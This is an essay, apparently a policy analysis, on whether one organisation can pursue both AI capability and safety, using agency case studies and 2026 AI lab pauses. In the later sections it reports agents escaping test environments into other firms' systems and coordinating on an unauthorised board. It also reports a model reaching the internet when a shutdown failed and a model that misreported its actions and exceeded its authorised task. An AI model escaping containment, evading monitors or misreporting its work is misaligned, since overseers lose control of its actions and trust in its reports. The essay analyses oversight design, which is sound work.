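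The size of the bonus should depend on k, which is negative when capability work makes safety work easier, as it did when human feedback made a model both more useful and more truthful. If k is −0.5 and both kinds of work are worth 10, the bonus should rise to 15. But k is positive when a month of tests delays a launch. An AI programme would do both kinds of work, and rewards for milestones would do the most harm late in a project, when testing and launching compete for the same weeks.

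An employer can protect a task that is hard to measure in two ways. It can weaken the rewards for competing work, or it can divide the jobs, giving one worker the easily measured tasks with strong incentives and another the remaining tasks with weaker incentives. An AI programme could pay its capability engineers for milestones and give its safety engineers a salary that doesn't depend on launch dates. Both groups could still work in one programme, because the result is about dividing jobs, not organisations. Dividing the jobs helps less with work such as designing a grader, where a single decision affects both capability and safety.

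### Agencies with several goals

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applied this theory to US federal agencies, with Congress in the place of the employer. Congress can't pay an agency a bonus, but it can raise or cut its budget and call its head to an unpleasant hearing. Biber concluded that agencies will systematically neglect a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with one that is easier to measure. His main case is the Forest Service, where officials can count logs much more easily than rare animals that hide, and which critics accused of favouring timber over conservation.

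An agency can neglect safety in this way without being corrupt or under the influence of industry. Even officials who share all of Congress's goals have to prove their results to a Congress that can't be sure of their motives, and they can prove only some of them. They could escape the problem by inventing better measures for the neglected goal, but Biber thinks that habit, a strong sense of mission and the professional training of the staff often prevent this. He describes several remedies, all of which have costs:

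- Congress can take decisions back. In 1964 it reserved for itself the power to create wilderness areas, and it has since had to pass dozens of statutes about them.
- It can split the agency. This works badly when the goals are intertwined. Separate agencies for logging, mining and grazing on the same land would need a coordinator, who would then face the original conflict.
- It can try to change the agency's culture. Since 1970, agencies have had to study the environmental effects of their major projects, so they have hired biologists and other specialists who care about those effects.
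- It can ask another agency to comment on decisions or give it power to block them. Comments are cheap but easy to ignore, while a power to block is more effective but leads to delay and lawsuits.

Statistical studies support the worry that organisations perform worse when they have competing duties. Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, used White House ratings of federal programmes and found that regulators with other major duties performed worse than those without. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) found that agencies with more programmes did worse, largely because they were more likely to take conflicting stances towards the same people. A national AI programme could easily take such conflicting stances if it gave AI companies contracts and priority for chips while also policing them.

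These findings don't show that splitting an agency would improve it. Congress may combine duties where the work is especially difficult or entangled, so the work itself could explain part of the poor performance. Carrigan argued that one agency can do better than two when the tasks need close coordination. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) reached the same conclusion with a formal model, and found that coordination matters most when unclear priorities do the most damage.

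After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress considered whether the Federal Reserve should both supervise banks and set monetary policy. Critics said that setting policy kept it from supervising properly, and that it might even set policy to hide its failures as a supervisor. Defenders replied that supervision gave it data it needed to set policy. Congress left both jobs with the Federal Reserve but created a vice chairman for supervision.

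Lee (2019), a law professor at the University of Southern California, argued that an agency with a core mission will attend selectively to its other duties. Congress can avoid this by assigning those duties to other agencies, but giving every agency one core mission has drawbacks too.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations and license the stations as safe. It also developed its own reactors. Its regulatory staff reviewed the companies' designs but reported to the same commissioners who were responsible for the industry's growth.

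Critics argued that this conflict made the commission a poor safety regulator, and Congress split it in 1974. As Biber recounts, a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, while research and development went to what became the Department of Energy.

The case is weaker evidence against a combined mission than its fame suggests. Congress acted on a conflict of interest, but no major power-station accident had shown what harm the conflict had done. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The old commission had approved its construction, but the new regulator had licensed it to operate. A regulator with no duty to promote nuclear power can still fail, although nobody knows whether the old commission would have done worse.

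The split also left most of the government's own reactors and weapons plants outside the authority of the new regulator, which licensed private power stations. The Department of Energy continued to judge the safety of its own sites. A government could likewise create a strong regulator for AI companies but exempt its own AI project, especially if the project was secret.

### The Minerals Management Service

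The Minerals Management Service had a similar mix of duties and far more money to collect. From 1982 it leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their royalties and inspected their rigs. Interior Secretary James Watt created it to promote offshore drilling, according to Grossman (2011). It brought in about $13 billion a year, Time reported, making it the government's largest source of revenue after the tax service. Its managers could report that revenue to Congress every year, but had no comparable figure for the blowouts they had prevented.

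The law called for "expeditious and orderly development" of offshore oil and gas, "subject to environmental safeguards", which reads like a firm limit on drilling. In practice, the engineer in charge of field operations approved the drilling plans, and environmental scientists who wanted changes had to work through him. One senior official said that he gave the two mandates equal weight, which meant that he could trade safeguards against more oil instead of treating them as a limit.

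In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and released several million barrels of oil. A presidential commission found that the federal agency regulating the industry had had a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" since its creation, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. The commission also found that the agency lacked money, technical expertise and adequate regulations. Bob Graham, the commission's co-chairman, said that regulators "were consistently outmatched" by the industry, as ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* reported.

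Graham's commission had found two separate failures. The agency had a reason to favour drilling because it collected the revenue, and its inspectors didn't know enough about how deepwater wells can fail. Moving revenue collection elsewhere addresses only the first failure. The second had grown as companies moved into deeper water and more complex geology while the agency's oversight stayed much the same.

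About a month after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would divide the agency. A separate revenue office opened in October 2010, and a year later the remaining work went to separate bureaus for leasing and safety. The Department of the Interior's *Reorganization of Offshore Energy Agencies* promised the safety bureau's engineers and inspectors more independence and more control over their budget. During the reorganisation, the commission's chairmen complained that all the divisions still reported to a single official. Process Engineering's *US final report* says the commission wanted fundamental changes to both the structure of oversight and the way overseers made decisions.

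Carrigan, who studied the agency in depth, thinks the usual account puts too much weight on its structure. He argues that political and public preferences can also shape an agency's priorities. If voters and presidents want more oil, a separate safety bureau will come under the same pressure. A separate AI safety agency would likewise answer to a president who had promised to beat China.

### NASA

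NASA is closer to a national AI programme, because it builds and operates the machines it has to keep safe. It also set a precedent for stopping in the middle of a race. On January 27, 1967, a fire during a launch-pad test killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts. NASA stopped crewed flights for about twenty months and redesigned the command module, even though it was trying to reach the Moon before the Soviet Union.

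*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a 2026 forum post, argues that this pause helped Apollo succeed. It credits NASA with review boards that could halt progress and with separate organisations for design and testing. It also claims that the Soviet Union kept going after its own failures, cut corners and lost.

Apollo 1 shows that a state programme can stop for more than a year during a race, although NASA's rival stopped too. The Soviet Union grounded its cosmonauts for about 18 months after a crash killed the pilot of Soyuz 1 in April 1967. NASA also changed its own sequence of tests in 1968, when it sent Apollo 8 around the Moon before any crew had flown the lunar module, which was late. NASA stopped after three men had died on the ground in front of their colleagues. A safety engineer with only a worrying test result would have had a much harder time getting the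 programme to stop.

By the 1980s the safety staff had little influence over the Space Shuttle. On January 28, 1986, Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch because hot gas had escaped past a rubber seal, or O-ring, in one of its booster rockets. All seven crew members died. Several earlier flights had come back with eroded seals, but managers came to accept the erosion because none of those flights had ended in disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

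NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Shuttles flew 24 times without losing a crew before the Challenger accident. If the engineers were right, 24 successes in a row would still happen 79 percent of the time (0.99 to the power of 24), so that record was hardly any evidence against their estimate. NASA eventually lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, about 1 in 68.

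In a teleconference the night before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned against flying in the cold, and managers overruled them. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported that nobody had invited NASA's safety staff to the teleconference, and that they had no representative on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown. After many hours of testimony, the commission was surprised that no witness had mentioned the safety staff.

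The position of safety staff in the organisation was part of the trouble. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the Shuttle's boosters, quality-assurance staff answered to the official who developed the hardware, as the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. Marshall sent only one copy of its monthly list of open problems to Houston, where the Shuttle programme had its head office, and that copy went to an engineer in an unrelated division.

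Most later accounts of Challenger rest on the commission's evidence, so they don't independently confirm its conclusions. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, which managed the boosters, points out that journalists and academics have mostly added analysis to support the commission's view that poor communication caused the accident. A history of that center may be biased against the commission's view, but the point about the evidence is fair.

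After Challenger, NASA created a central safety office under an associate administrator who reported directly to the head of the agency. This fixed the reporting line, one of the five tests of whether safety is co-equal. But on February 1, 2003, Columbia broke up on its way home, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of foam had hit its left wing 81.7 seconds after launch, according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*. Foam had struck Shuttles on earlier flights too, and managers had got used to it, as they had to the eroded seals.

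The board that investigated the accident found a "broken safety culture" in which cost and schedule had taken priority over safety, according to Warwick in FlightGlobal. NASA had cut the Shuttle's budget and workforce by 40 percent in the 1990s. The Shuttle's managers could still waive the programme's own technical requirements, and the safety staff depended on the programme for much of their funding. Safety staff could complain to the head of NASA, but the people responsible for keeping the Shuttle on schedule still decided whether to fly with a known fault.

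In its executive summary, published by Spaceflight Now, the board therefore recommended an independent safety organisation and an independent technical authority with complete control over specifications, requirements and waivers. Stephen Turcotte, a board member, told reporters, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins". The board also wanted NASA's headquarters to fund the technical authority directly.

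### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors is the office that runs the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. Admiral Hyman Rickover founded it in 1948 and led it for almost 34 years. It designs, buys, tests, maintains and disposes of the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers, and it trains the crews. It also sets and enforces the reactors' safety standards. Unlike a power company, it doesn't need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so one director is responsible both for producing reactors and for deciding whether they are safe.

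That director in 2003 was Admiral Frank Bowman, who testified to Congress after the loss of Columbia. Bowman said in *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman* that the Navy's nuclear ships had travelled 128 million miles since 1953 without a reactor accident. He was then responsible for 103 reactors, as many as in all the country's commercial power stations.

Bowman was describing his own organisation, and the record he gave covers only reactors. Two nuclear submarines, Thresher in 1963 and Scorpion in 1968, sank with everyone on board. After the loss of Thresher, the Navy set up a separate submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told the same House committee that his office was the authority for SUBSAFE's technical requirements. Builders need approval to depart from those requirements, the kind of check the Columbia board wanted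 at NASA.

Bowman described safety at Naval Reactors as "mainstreamed", meaning that every engineer, supplier and sailor is responsible for it and no separate department tries to impose it on them. He still kept a small section of full-time safety specialists, who maintained the models for safety analysis, kept a record of past problems, and checked independently that the staff were not getting used to threats.

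When a problem comes up, the engineers first work out which solutions are technically acceptable. They then fit one of those solutions to the budget and schedule, and ask for more time or money if they need it. A co-equal mission would likewise set the safety limit before weighing trade-offs.

The director also has unusual protection. By law he serves for eight years, holds the rank of a four-star admiral and has senior positions in both the Department of Energy and the Navy. His headquarters had only about 380 people, but its section heads averaged more than 25 years in the programme. New engineers spent six months on a graduate-level course, two weeks at a working reactor and some time in a shipyard.

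These methods impressed the people who wanted to reform NASA. The Columbia board told NASA to study several safety organisations, and a House committee questioned the head of Naval Reactors among others, according to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*. NASA had already begun studying the Navy's methods in August 2002, six months before Columbia was lost (NASA, 2003). The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) had close ties to the naval nuclear programme. Its executive secretary had worked at Naval Reactors' headquarters for 33 years, and five members of its support staff had come from the programme. They knew the programme well, but they were not neutral judges of whether NASA should copy its methods.

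### Why Naval Reactors did better

Part of the explanation is physics. The Navy uses pressurised water reactors, which largely regulate themselves. When the water gets hotter it becomes less dense, so it slows fewer neutrons, and the reaction weakens without anyone touching a control. But other organisations have had serious accidents with the same kind of reactor. The one at Three Mile Island was a pressurised water reactor, and so were those on the Soviet submarine K-19, where a reactor lost its coolant in 1961 and eight sailors died of radiation within weeks.

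Long tenure probably helped as well. An official who leaves after two years may never see the failure he caused. At Naval Reactors, a young engineer who designs a component may still be responsible for it when it is in service years later, and the director answers for each reactor until its disposal. Holmstrom and Milgrom show why this should work: a worker who gains only from this month's output may wear out an asset, but has a reason to look after it if he gains from its future value. Long service also makes safety easier to measure, because more failures appear while the responsible person is still there.

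Technical expertise helps explain why Naval Reactors did better than the Minerals Management Service, whose inspectors often knew less than the companies they inspected. It can't explain why Naval Reactors did better than NASA, because the engineers at Thiokol understood the O-rings well enough to object to the Challenger launch but had no power to stop it. At Naval Reactors, the people with the technical knowledge also had the authority to act on it.

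The Navy's product also mattered. The Idaho National Laboratory explains in a history of the Navy's work there that engineers tried to make every part free of error and to train the operators thoroughly, because a submarine's crew can't escape a reactor accident. A reactor that breaks down at sea is a military failure as well as a danger, so careful engineering served both capability and safety. In the multitask model, k was therefore often negative for the Navy, while at NASA it was often positive because fixing a seal or a foam panel meant missing a launch date.

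Separate funding is harder to assess. The Shuttle's safety staff relied for their funding on the programme they were supposed to check, which is a plausible reason for their weakness. Bowman said his engineers asked for more money when they needed it, but he didn't say how often they got it. Naval Reactors also pays for its safety and development work from the same programme, so separate funding can't be essential in every case.

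All these explanations rest on one successful organisation, so it is easy to credit its success to every feature it has. Rickover warned Congress about this in 1979, saying that people always expected him to have a simple trick, but that his programme worked as a whole and each element depended on the others. A government that copied the eight-year term but not the training or the technical standards might only end up with a bad director who was hard to remove.

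### Doing safety work and judging it

Builders can do two kinds of safety work. They can do the engineering, such as redesigning a seal or testing a reactor's cooling system, and they can judge whether the result is safe enough, by setting the requirements, granting exceptions and deciding whether to go ahead. People who argue about combined missions often treat the two as one, but separating them changes how the four cases look.

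| Case | Who did the safety engineering | Who judged it | What the judge also had to deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power before 1974 | Power companies, reactor makers and government laboratories | The Atomic Energy Commission | A growing nuclear industry |
| Offshore oil before 2010 | Drilling companies | The Minerals Management Service | Leases and revenue |
| The Space Shuttle | NASA and its contractors | Mainly the Shuttle's managers | Flights on schedule |
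| Naval reactors | Naval Reactors, its laboratories and its contractors | The director of Naval Reactors | Working reactors for the fleet |

In every case the builders did most of the safety engineering. The reformers left that work with them but changed who judged it. Reactor makers still designed cooling systems after 1974, and oil companies still designed wells after 2010. These cases therefore give very little support to the idea that a national AI programme should leave safety engineering to a separate body. They are much better evidence that the people responsible for the deadline shouldn't decide whether the system is safe enough.

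Naval Reactors is the exception, though a partial one. Contractors do much of the design and manufacturing, and headquarters staff check their work as a well-informed and demanding customer would, which puts some distance between the engineers who make a component and those who approve it. The director still judges the safety of reactors that he is responsible for delivering, and the arrangement has worked for more than 70 years.

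Separating the people who judge a technology from those who build it also has a drawback, because people learn to judge a technology largely by working on it. An inspector who has never designed a well may miss a serious flaw, and a researcher who leaves a laboratory to become an inspector gradually loses touch with the technology. Carrigan found a similar trade-off within agencies, where separating groups makes conflicts easier to manage but coordination harder. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* warns that separating conflicting missions inside an organisation can lead to coordination failures.

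The technical authority that the Columbia board proposed is a compromise between independence and knowledge. Its engineers would work for NASA and know the Shuttle well, but would not be responsible for the Shuttle's schedule. An AI programme could do something similar with engineers who had recently trained models and whose pay and promotion no longer depended on the next model.

### How far the cases carry over to AI

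The multitask model applies to AI more easily than any of the historical cases do, because it depends on measurement and not on a particular technology. AI safety is also harder to measure than most other kinds of safety, because an AI system may detect a test and behave better during it, whereas a reactor behaves the same whether or not an inspector is present. An AI programme could therefore reward good safety scores and still produce a dangerous system.

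The Atomic Energy Commission and the Minerals Management Service mostly oversaw private companies, so they are relevant to a programme that pays AI companies to build systems and then decides whether those systems are safe. Making the regulator independent would not close the gap in expertise between it and the companies. That gap could be worse in AI than in offshore oil, because the technology changes faster and many of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that built them.

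NASA's accidents are a good analogy for AI in one respect. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* argues that each AI release without a catastrophe makes the next one seem safer, just as each flight that returned safely with an eroded seal did. But a short run of successes is weak evidence of safety. If a programme released ten major models without a catastrophe, the record would still be consistent with a risk of 26 percent per model, because at that risk ten successes in a row would happen about 5 percent of the time. A programme will never have enough frontier models to prove a low risk by counting successes, so it has to rely on understanding how the models might fail.

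The Shuttle comparison is misleading in another way, because when NASA lost a Shuttle, the damage was limited, and investigators could examine the wreckage and the agency could fix the fault before flying again. Apollo's pause also came after an accident. An AI programme can learn this way from small failures, such as an agent that escapes its restrictions and causes limited harm, but not from a failure that nobody can contain. Someone must therefore be able to stop the work based on evidence that falls well short of an accident.

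Naval Reactors is the hardest case to apply to AI. Its engineers have spent decades refining one type of machine, and they know well how it fails. AI developers replace their models within months and often can't explain why a model did what it did. A director who ran an AI programme for eight years would oversee many generations of systems, so early experience might not help much with the later ones. AI systems also have no known counterpart to the physics that slows the reaction when a reactor overheats.

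The Navy also operates its reactors itself. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that much of the harm from advanced AI would come after release, when people use the models for malicious purposes. Naval Reactors can choose and train everyone who operates its reactors, but a company can't do this for millions of users. A national programme that kept its most powerful models inside secure facilities would be more like the Navy in this respect, although it still wouldn't understand how its models fail as well as the Navy understands how reactors fail.

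An AI programme could still copy some of Naval Reactors' habits, including long service, thorough training and a small team that checks whether staff have grown used to danger. It could also put technical acceptability ahead of the schedule, but that rule only works if engineers know which options are acceptable. Rickover's successors can usually tell which are acceptable for a reactor. The developers of a new AI system may have to judge with very little evidence, and a director under pressure to finish first is badly placed to make that judgment alone.

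## What AI companies that pursue both aims have done

The leading AI companies already work much as a combined mission would. OpenAI and Anthropic each train some of the most capable models in the world and employ engineers to keep those models under control. At each company, one chief executive is responsible for both jobs while under pressure from competitors. These companies build what a national AI programme would build, while reactors and spacecraft are only analogies, so the companies' conduct is the closest evidence of what happens when safety requires sacrifices.

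### Two promises

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. It gave the team four years to work out how to control superintelligent systems and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by that date. The promise did not cover later purchases, so if OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, the team's share would fall to 2 percent.

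Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that products had taken priority over safety. Fortune, citing people who knew the team's work, reported the same month that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. The promise set no yearly amounts and gave nobody outside the company the power to enforce it, so the team could do little about a refusal except complain or leave.

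Anthropic's best-known promise was to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which matched levels of dangerous capability with required safeguards. Anthropic withdrew the promise when it updated the policy in February 2026, according to Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on roadmaps of planned safety work and published risk reports.

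Anthropic gave competition as its reason. It argued that if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The argument is reasonable and fits the race model described earlier, in which only the winner's precautions matter. But a careless company can make the same argument as easily as a careful one, and no company will pause if they all act on it.

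The change also turned a limit into something closer to an aim that is weighed against others. The old policy required a pause if safeguards were inadequate, whatever other companies were doing, but now a rival's progress can outweigh the inadequacy of the safeguards. A national programme with the same rule would lose its duty to pause when its lead over China looked small.

### The incidents of 2026

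In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also got into four other services that OpenAI has not named, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). METR, a non-profit evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

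Other companies soon reported similar events, which KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists by date. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations. A Meta model broke into another company. Google reported in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

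These incidents favour a separate safety body less clearly than they might seem to, since testers who don't build models can also fail to contain them. Meta's model reached the internet because of a misconfiguration during testing by Irregular, an outside security firm.

OpenAI's explanation of its own failure is more useful for designing a programme. The company already had monitors that could catch agents misbehaving. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI had concentrated them on internal use of its frontier models and on its most important training runs, and had left some other work with tools unmonitored. OpenAI later tested the safeguards that its public products had at the time, and believes they would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. If that is right, the company had the necessary engineering but no rule that every powerful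 model must run with it.

Monitoring uses computing power, which gives a developer a reason to leave such gaps. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. (This is unrelated to the 20 percent promised in 2023.) A capability team that needs 1,000 processors for a monitored experiment must therefore find about 200 more or run a smaller experiment. In a national programme, a director with a deadline would face that choice for every experiment.

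### What the companies stopped

Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any task that involved executing code or using tools with internet access. It restored this work one type at a time and moved safety and alignment research to the new, more secure environments first. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release.

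A second danger prolonged part of the halt. OpenAI had found signs that Astra, an unreleased model, could discover and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI confirmed this on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026), which placed the model at the "Critical" level of the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. By then, OpenAI had restarted its largest reinforcement-learning run under new security requirements.

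Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic insisted that its own precautions were strong enough to make a slowdown unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic did not immediately follow OpenAI, but on August 31 it disclosed in its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

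OpenAI's second pause began on September 20, when a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Rules OpenAI had published a month earlier gave staff 30 minutes to show that a highest-priority alert was a false alarm; otherwise, they were expected to pause the run. If this alert had that priority, the run continued for about five times as long as the rules allowed. A head of safety with full authority to stop a run would have had the same trouble, because using that authority requires a working shutdown mechanism.

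OpenAI used the pause to repair the switch and to have teams of agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restrictions and reach the live internet. OpenAI also said that the agents had found no route that an agent could trivially exploit undetected by the monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI resumed training on October 1. It announced this on October 23 and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

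Of the halts, OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra came closest to what a safety team is for. The company had planned to release the model in October, but Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". On September 1, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date. In a test with planted temptations to attack nearby security systems, the older GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to do so in 56 percent of runs and the original Astra in none. But GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to exceed its authorised task without asking, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

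On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's latest delay. Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the decision. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused general releases of new advanced models, and is using the extra weeks to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that better protect its model weights.

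| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | How long | Who decided | Did work resume? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | The Hugging Face breach, then signs of Astra's cyber abilities | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run until August 28 | OpenAI | Yes, but some small experimental runs remained on hold on September 1 |
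| Anthropic, disclosed August 31 | Came after its models had broken into three organisations | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Anthropic | Probably, since Anthropic described a temporary pause |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models with tools | 11 days | OpenAI | Yes, on October 1 |
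| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal alignment tests | The planned October release | Open-ended | OpenAI | No October release |
| Anthropic, November | No incident; a higher safety standard | Pretraining of its next model, and general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for pretraining | Anthropic | Not by the start of December; pretraining due in January |

### Can a combined organisation stop itself?

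The companies' record offers some support for a combined mission. In about five months, two fiercely competing companies halted valuable work five times, although no law required it. OpenAI says its first pause brought great cost and delay to its research, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI shelved the model the day before its annual developer conference. OpenAI held back a finished product because of test results alone, whereas NASA's managers launched Challenger despite their engineers' warnings.

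Combining safety and capability work in one company probably helped, because OpenAI could turn what it learned from the July breach into new tests and training within weeks. An outside regulator would have needed access and legal grounds to act.

A less favourable reading is that the companies mostly stopped after harm had occurred, and set their own terms for stopping. Three of the five halts came after models had broken out of their environments, in two cases into other people's systems. OpenAI's second pause began 23 days after it restarted its largest run, so the first had not fixed the problem. Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, told Axios in August that OpenAI's researchers were worried because the problem seemed more widespread than they had first thought.

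The companies also set the conditions for resuming training. OpenAI decided which fixes were sufficient and resumed training before METR and Redwood Research had verified its fixes for the flaws they had found. It was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework while its models were reaching the framework's limits, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The old framework clearly needed revision because it had not prevented the breach, but a company that can rewrite its limits can also loosen them, as Anthropic did in February.

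Both readings fit the facts, partly because the facts are incomplete. Outsiders learn about runs that companies stop and runs that cause visible harm, but seldom about runs that a safety engineer wanted to stop and a manager allowed to continue. Nobody can therefore calculate how often these companies stop a run when they should.

None of the halts has yet tested what a company would do if stopping meant losing the race. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei, who considers six weeks a very substantial delay because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, six weeks would use up between 12 and 23 percent of a 6-to-12-month lead over China, and nearly half of a three-month lead over an American competitor. That loss is significant,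 but a company can survive it. OpenAI could also withstand its first pause, since it still began releasing Astra in early September.

Judged by the tests for co-equal safety, both companies have shown that they can delay a schedule when safety work is late, but they do much worse on authority and reporting lines. OpenAI's monitoring rules let staff pause a run after an alert, but the safety, security and research teams share that duty and all answer to the same management. In all five cases, the people who decided to stop were also responsible for the company's commercial success, and they could have chosen not to.

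### The companies' own calls for limits

The companies' leaders have themselves begun to ask for outside limits. In September 2026 OpenAI said that safety cases should precede further frontier training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under such a rule a run would need approval to start, but the case would be hard to write because the model would not exist yet. The engineers would have to argue from earlier models, the security of the training environment and their ability to shut the run down. OpenAI had failed to shut a run down promptly that same month. The safety case would act as a check only if someone other than the company approved it.

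In the same month, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow capability growth so that work on risks can keep up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the idea. Amodei wanted companies to give outside evaluators access similar to employees', democratic governments and industry to govern the pace together, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its chip export controls.

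Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into an outline for legislation. He wants the law to require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, to limit how quickly AI can improve itself, and to control the pace of the frontier as a whole. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the details:

- Companies would assess a frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, and not only when they release it.
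- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block a training run, an internal use or a release.
- After a large advance, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to build its successors, except for safety work.
- A qualified agency would set capability thresholds that no model could pass without matching improvements in safety. Amodei proposes no figures for them.

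The waiting period is meant to prevent a runaway process in which each model quickly builds a better one with little human involvement. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait, roughly a sixth to a quarter of what Amodei recommends for everyone. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei said Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and would extend the training delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. He presents all these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

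Amodei says self-regulation is not enough, because one company that refused to comply could endanger the public. This is strong support for the less favourable reading, since his own company had just delayed its model. The proposed law would bind Anthropic too, and would burden it more than its voluntary measures do, which counts against the suspicion that he wants rules to burden his competitors. OpenAI echoed his call for guardrails (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Both companies had already accepted voluntary controls under the White House accord.

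Amodei calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. His strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", is for a successful company to adopt good practices that its competitors then copy to attract staff and customers. He admits that this works better for a company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

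thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore racing towards superintelligence and inducing others to do the same. The trade is a poor one, in his view, because even Anthropic's best practices are badly inadequate and a company could set an example from second place. Whether he is right depends on how much safety the example buys and how much speed it adds, and nobody has measured either. But his objection applies with more force to a state programme, which would have a lead over its rival as its official purpose.

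### What a state programme would change

A government programme would have no investors, which could make longer halts possible. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on November 19. Its new shareholders expect products, whereas a publicly funded programme would lose no customers while its models were on hold. The longest completed halt in the table lasted only weeks, while NASA stopped crewed Apollo flights for about twenty months.

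A national programme would still face competition, but from a rival state. Amodei already cites authoritarian rivals as a reason not to stop, even though his company exists to sell AI rather than to defeat China. A chief executive who pauses for too long may lose market share, while the director of a national programme who did so could be accused of endangering the country.

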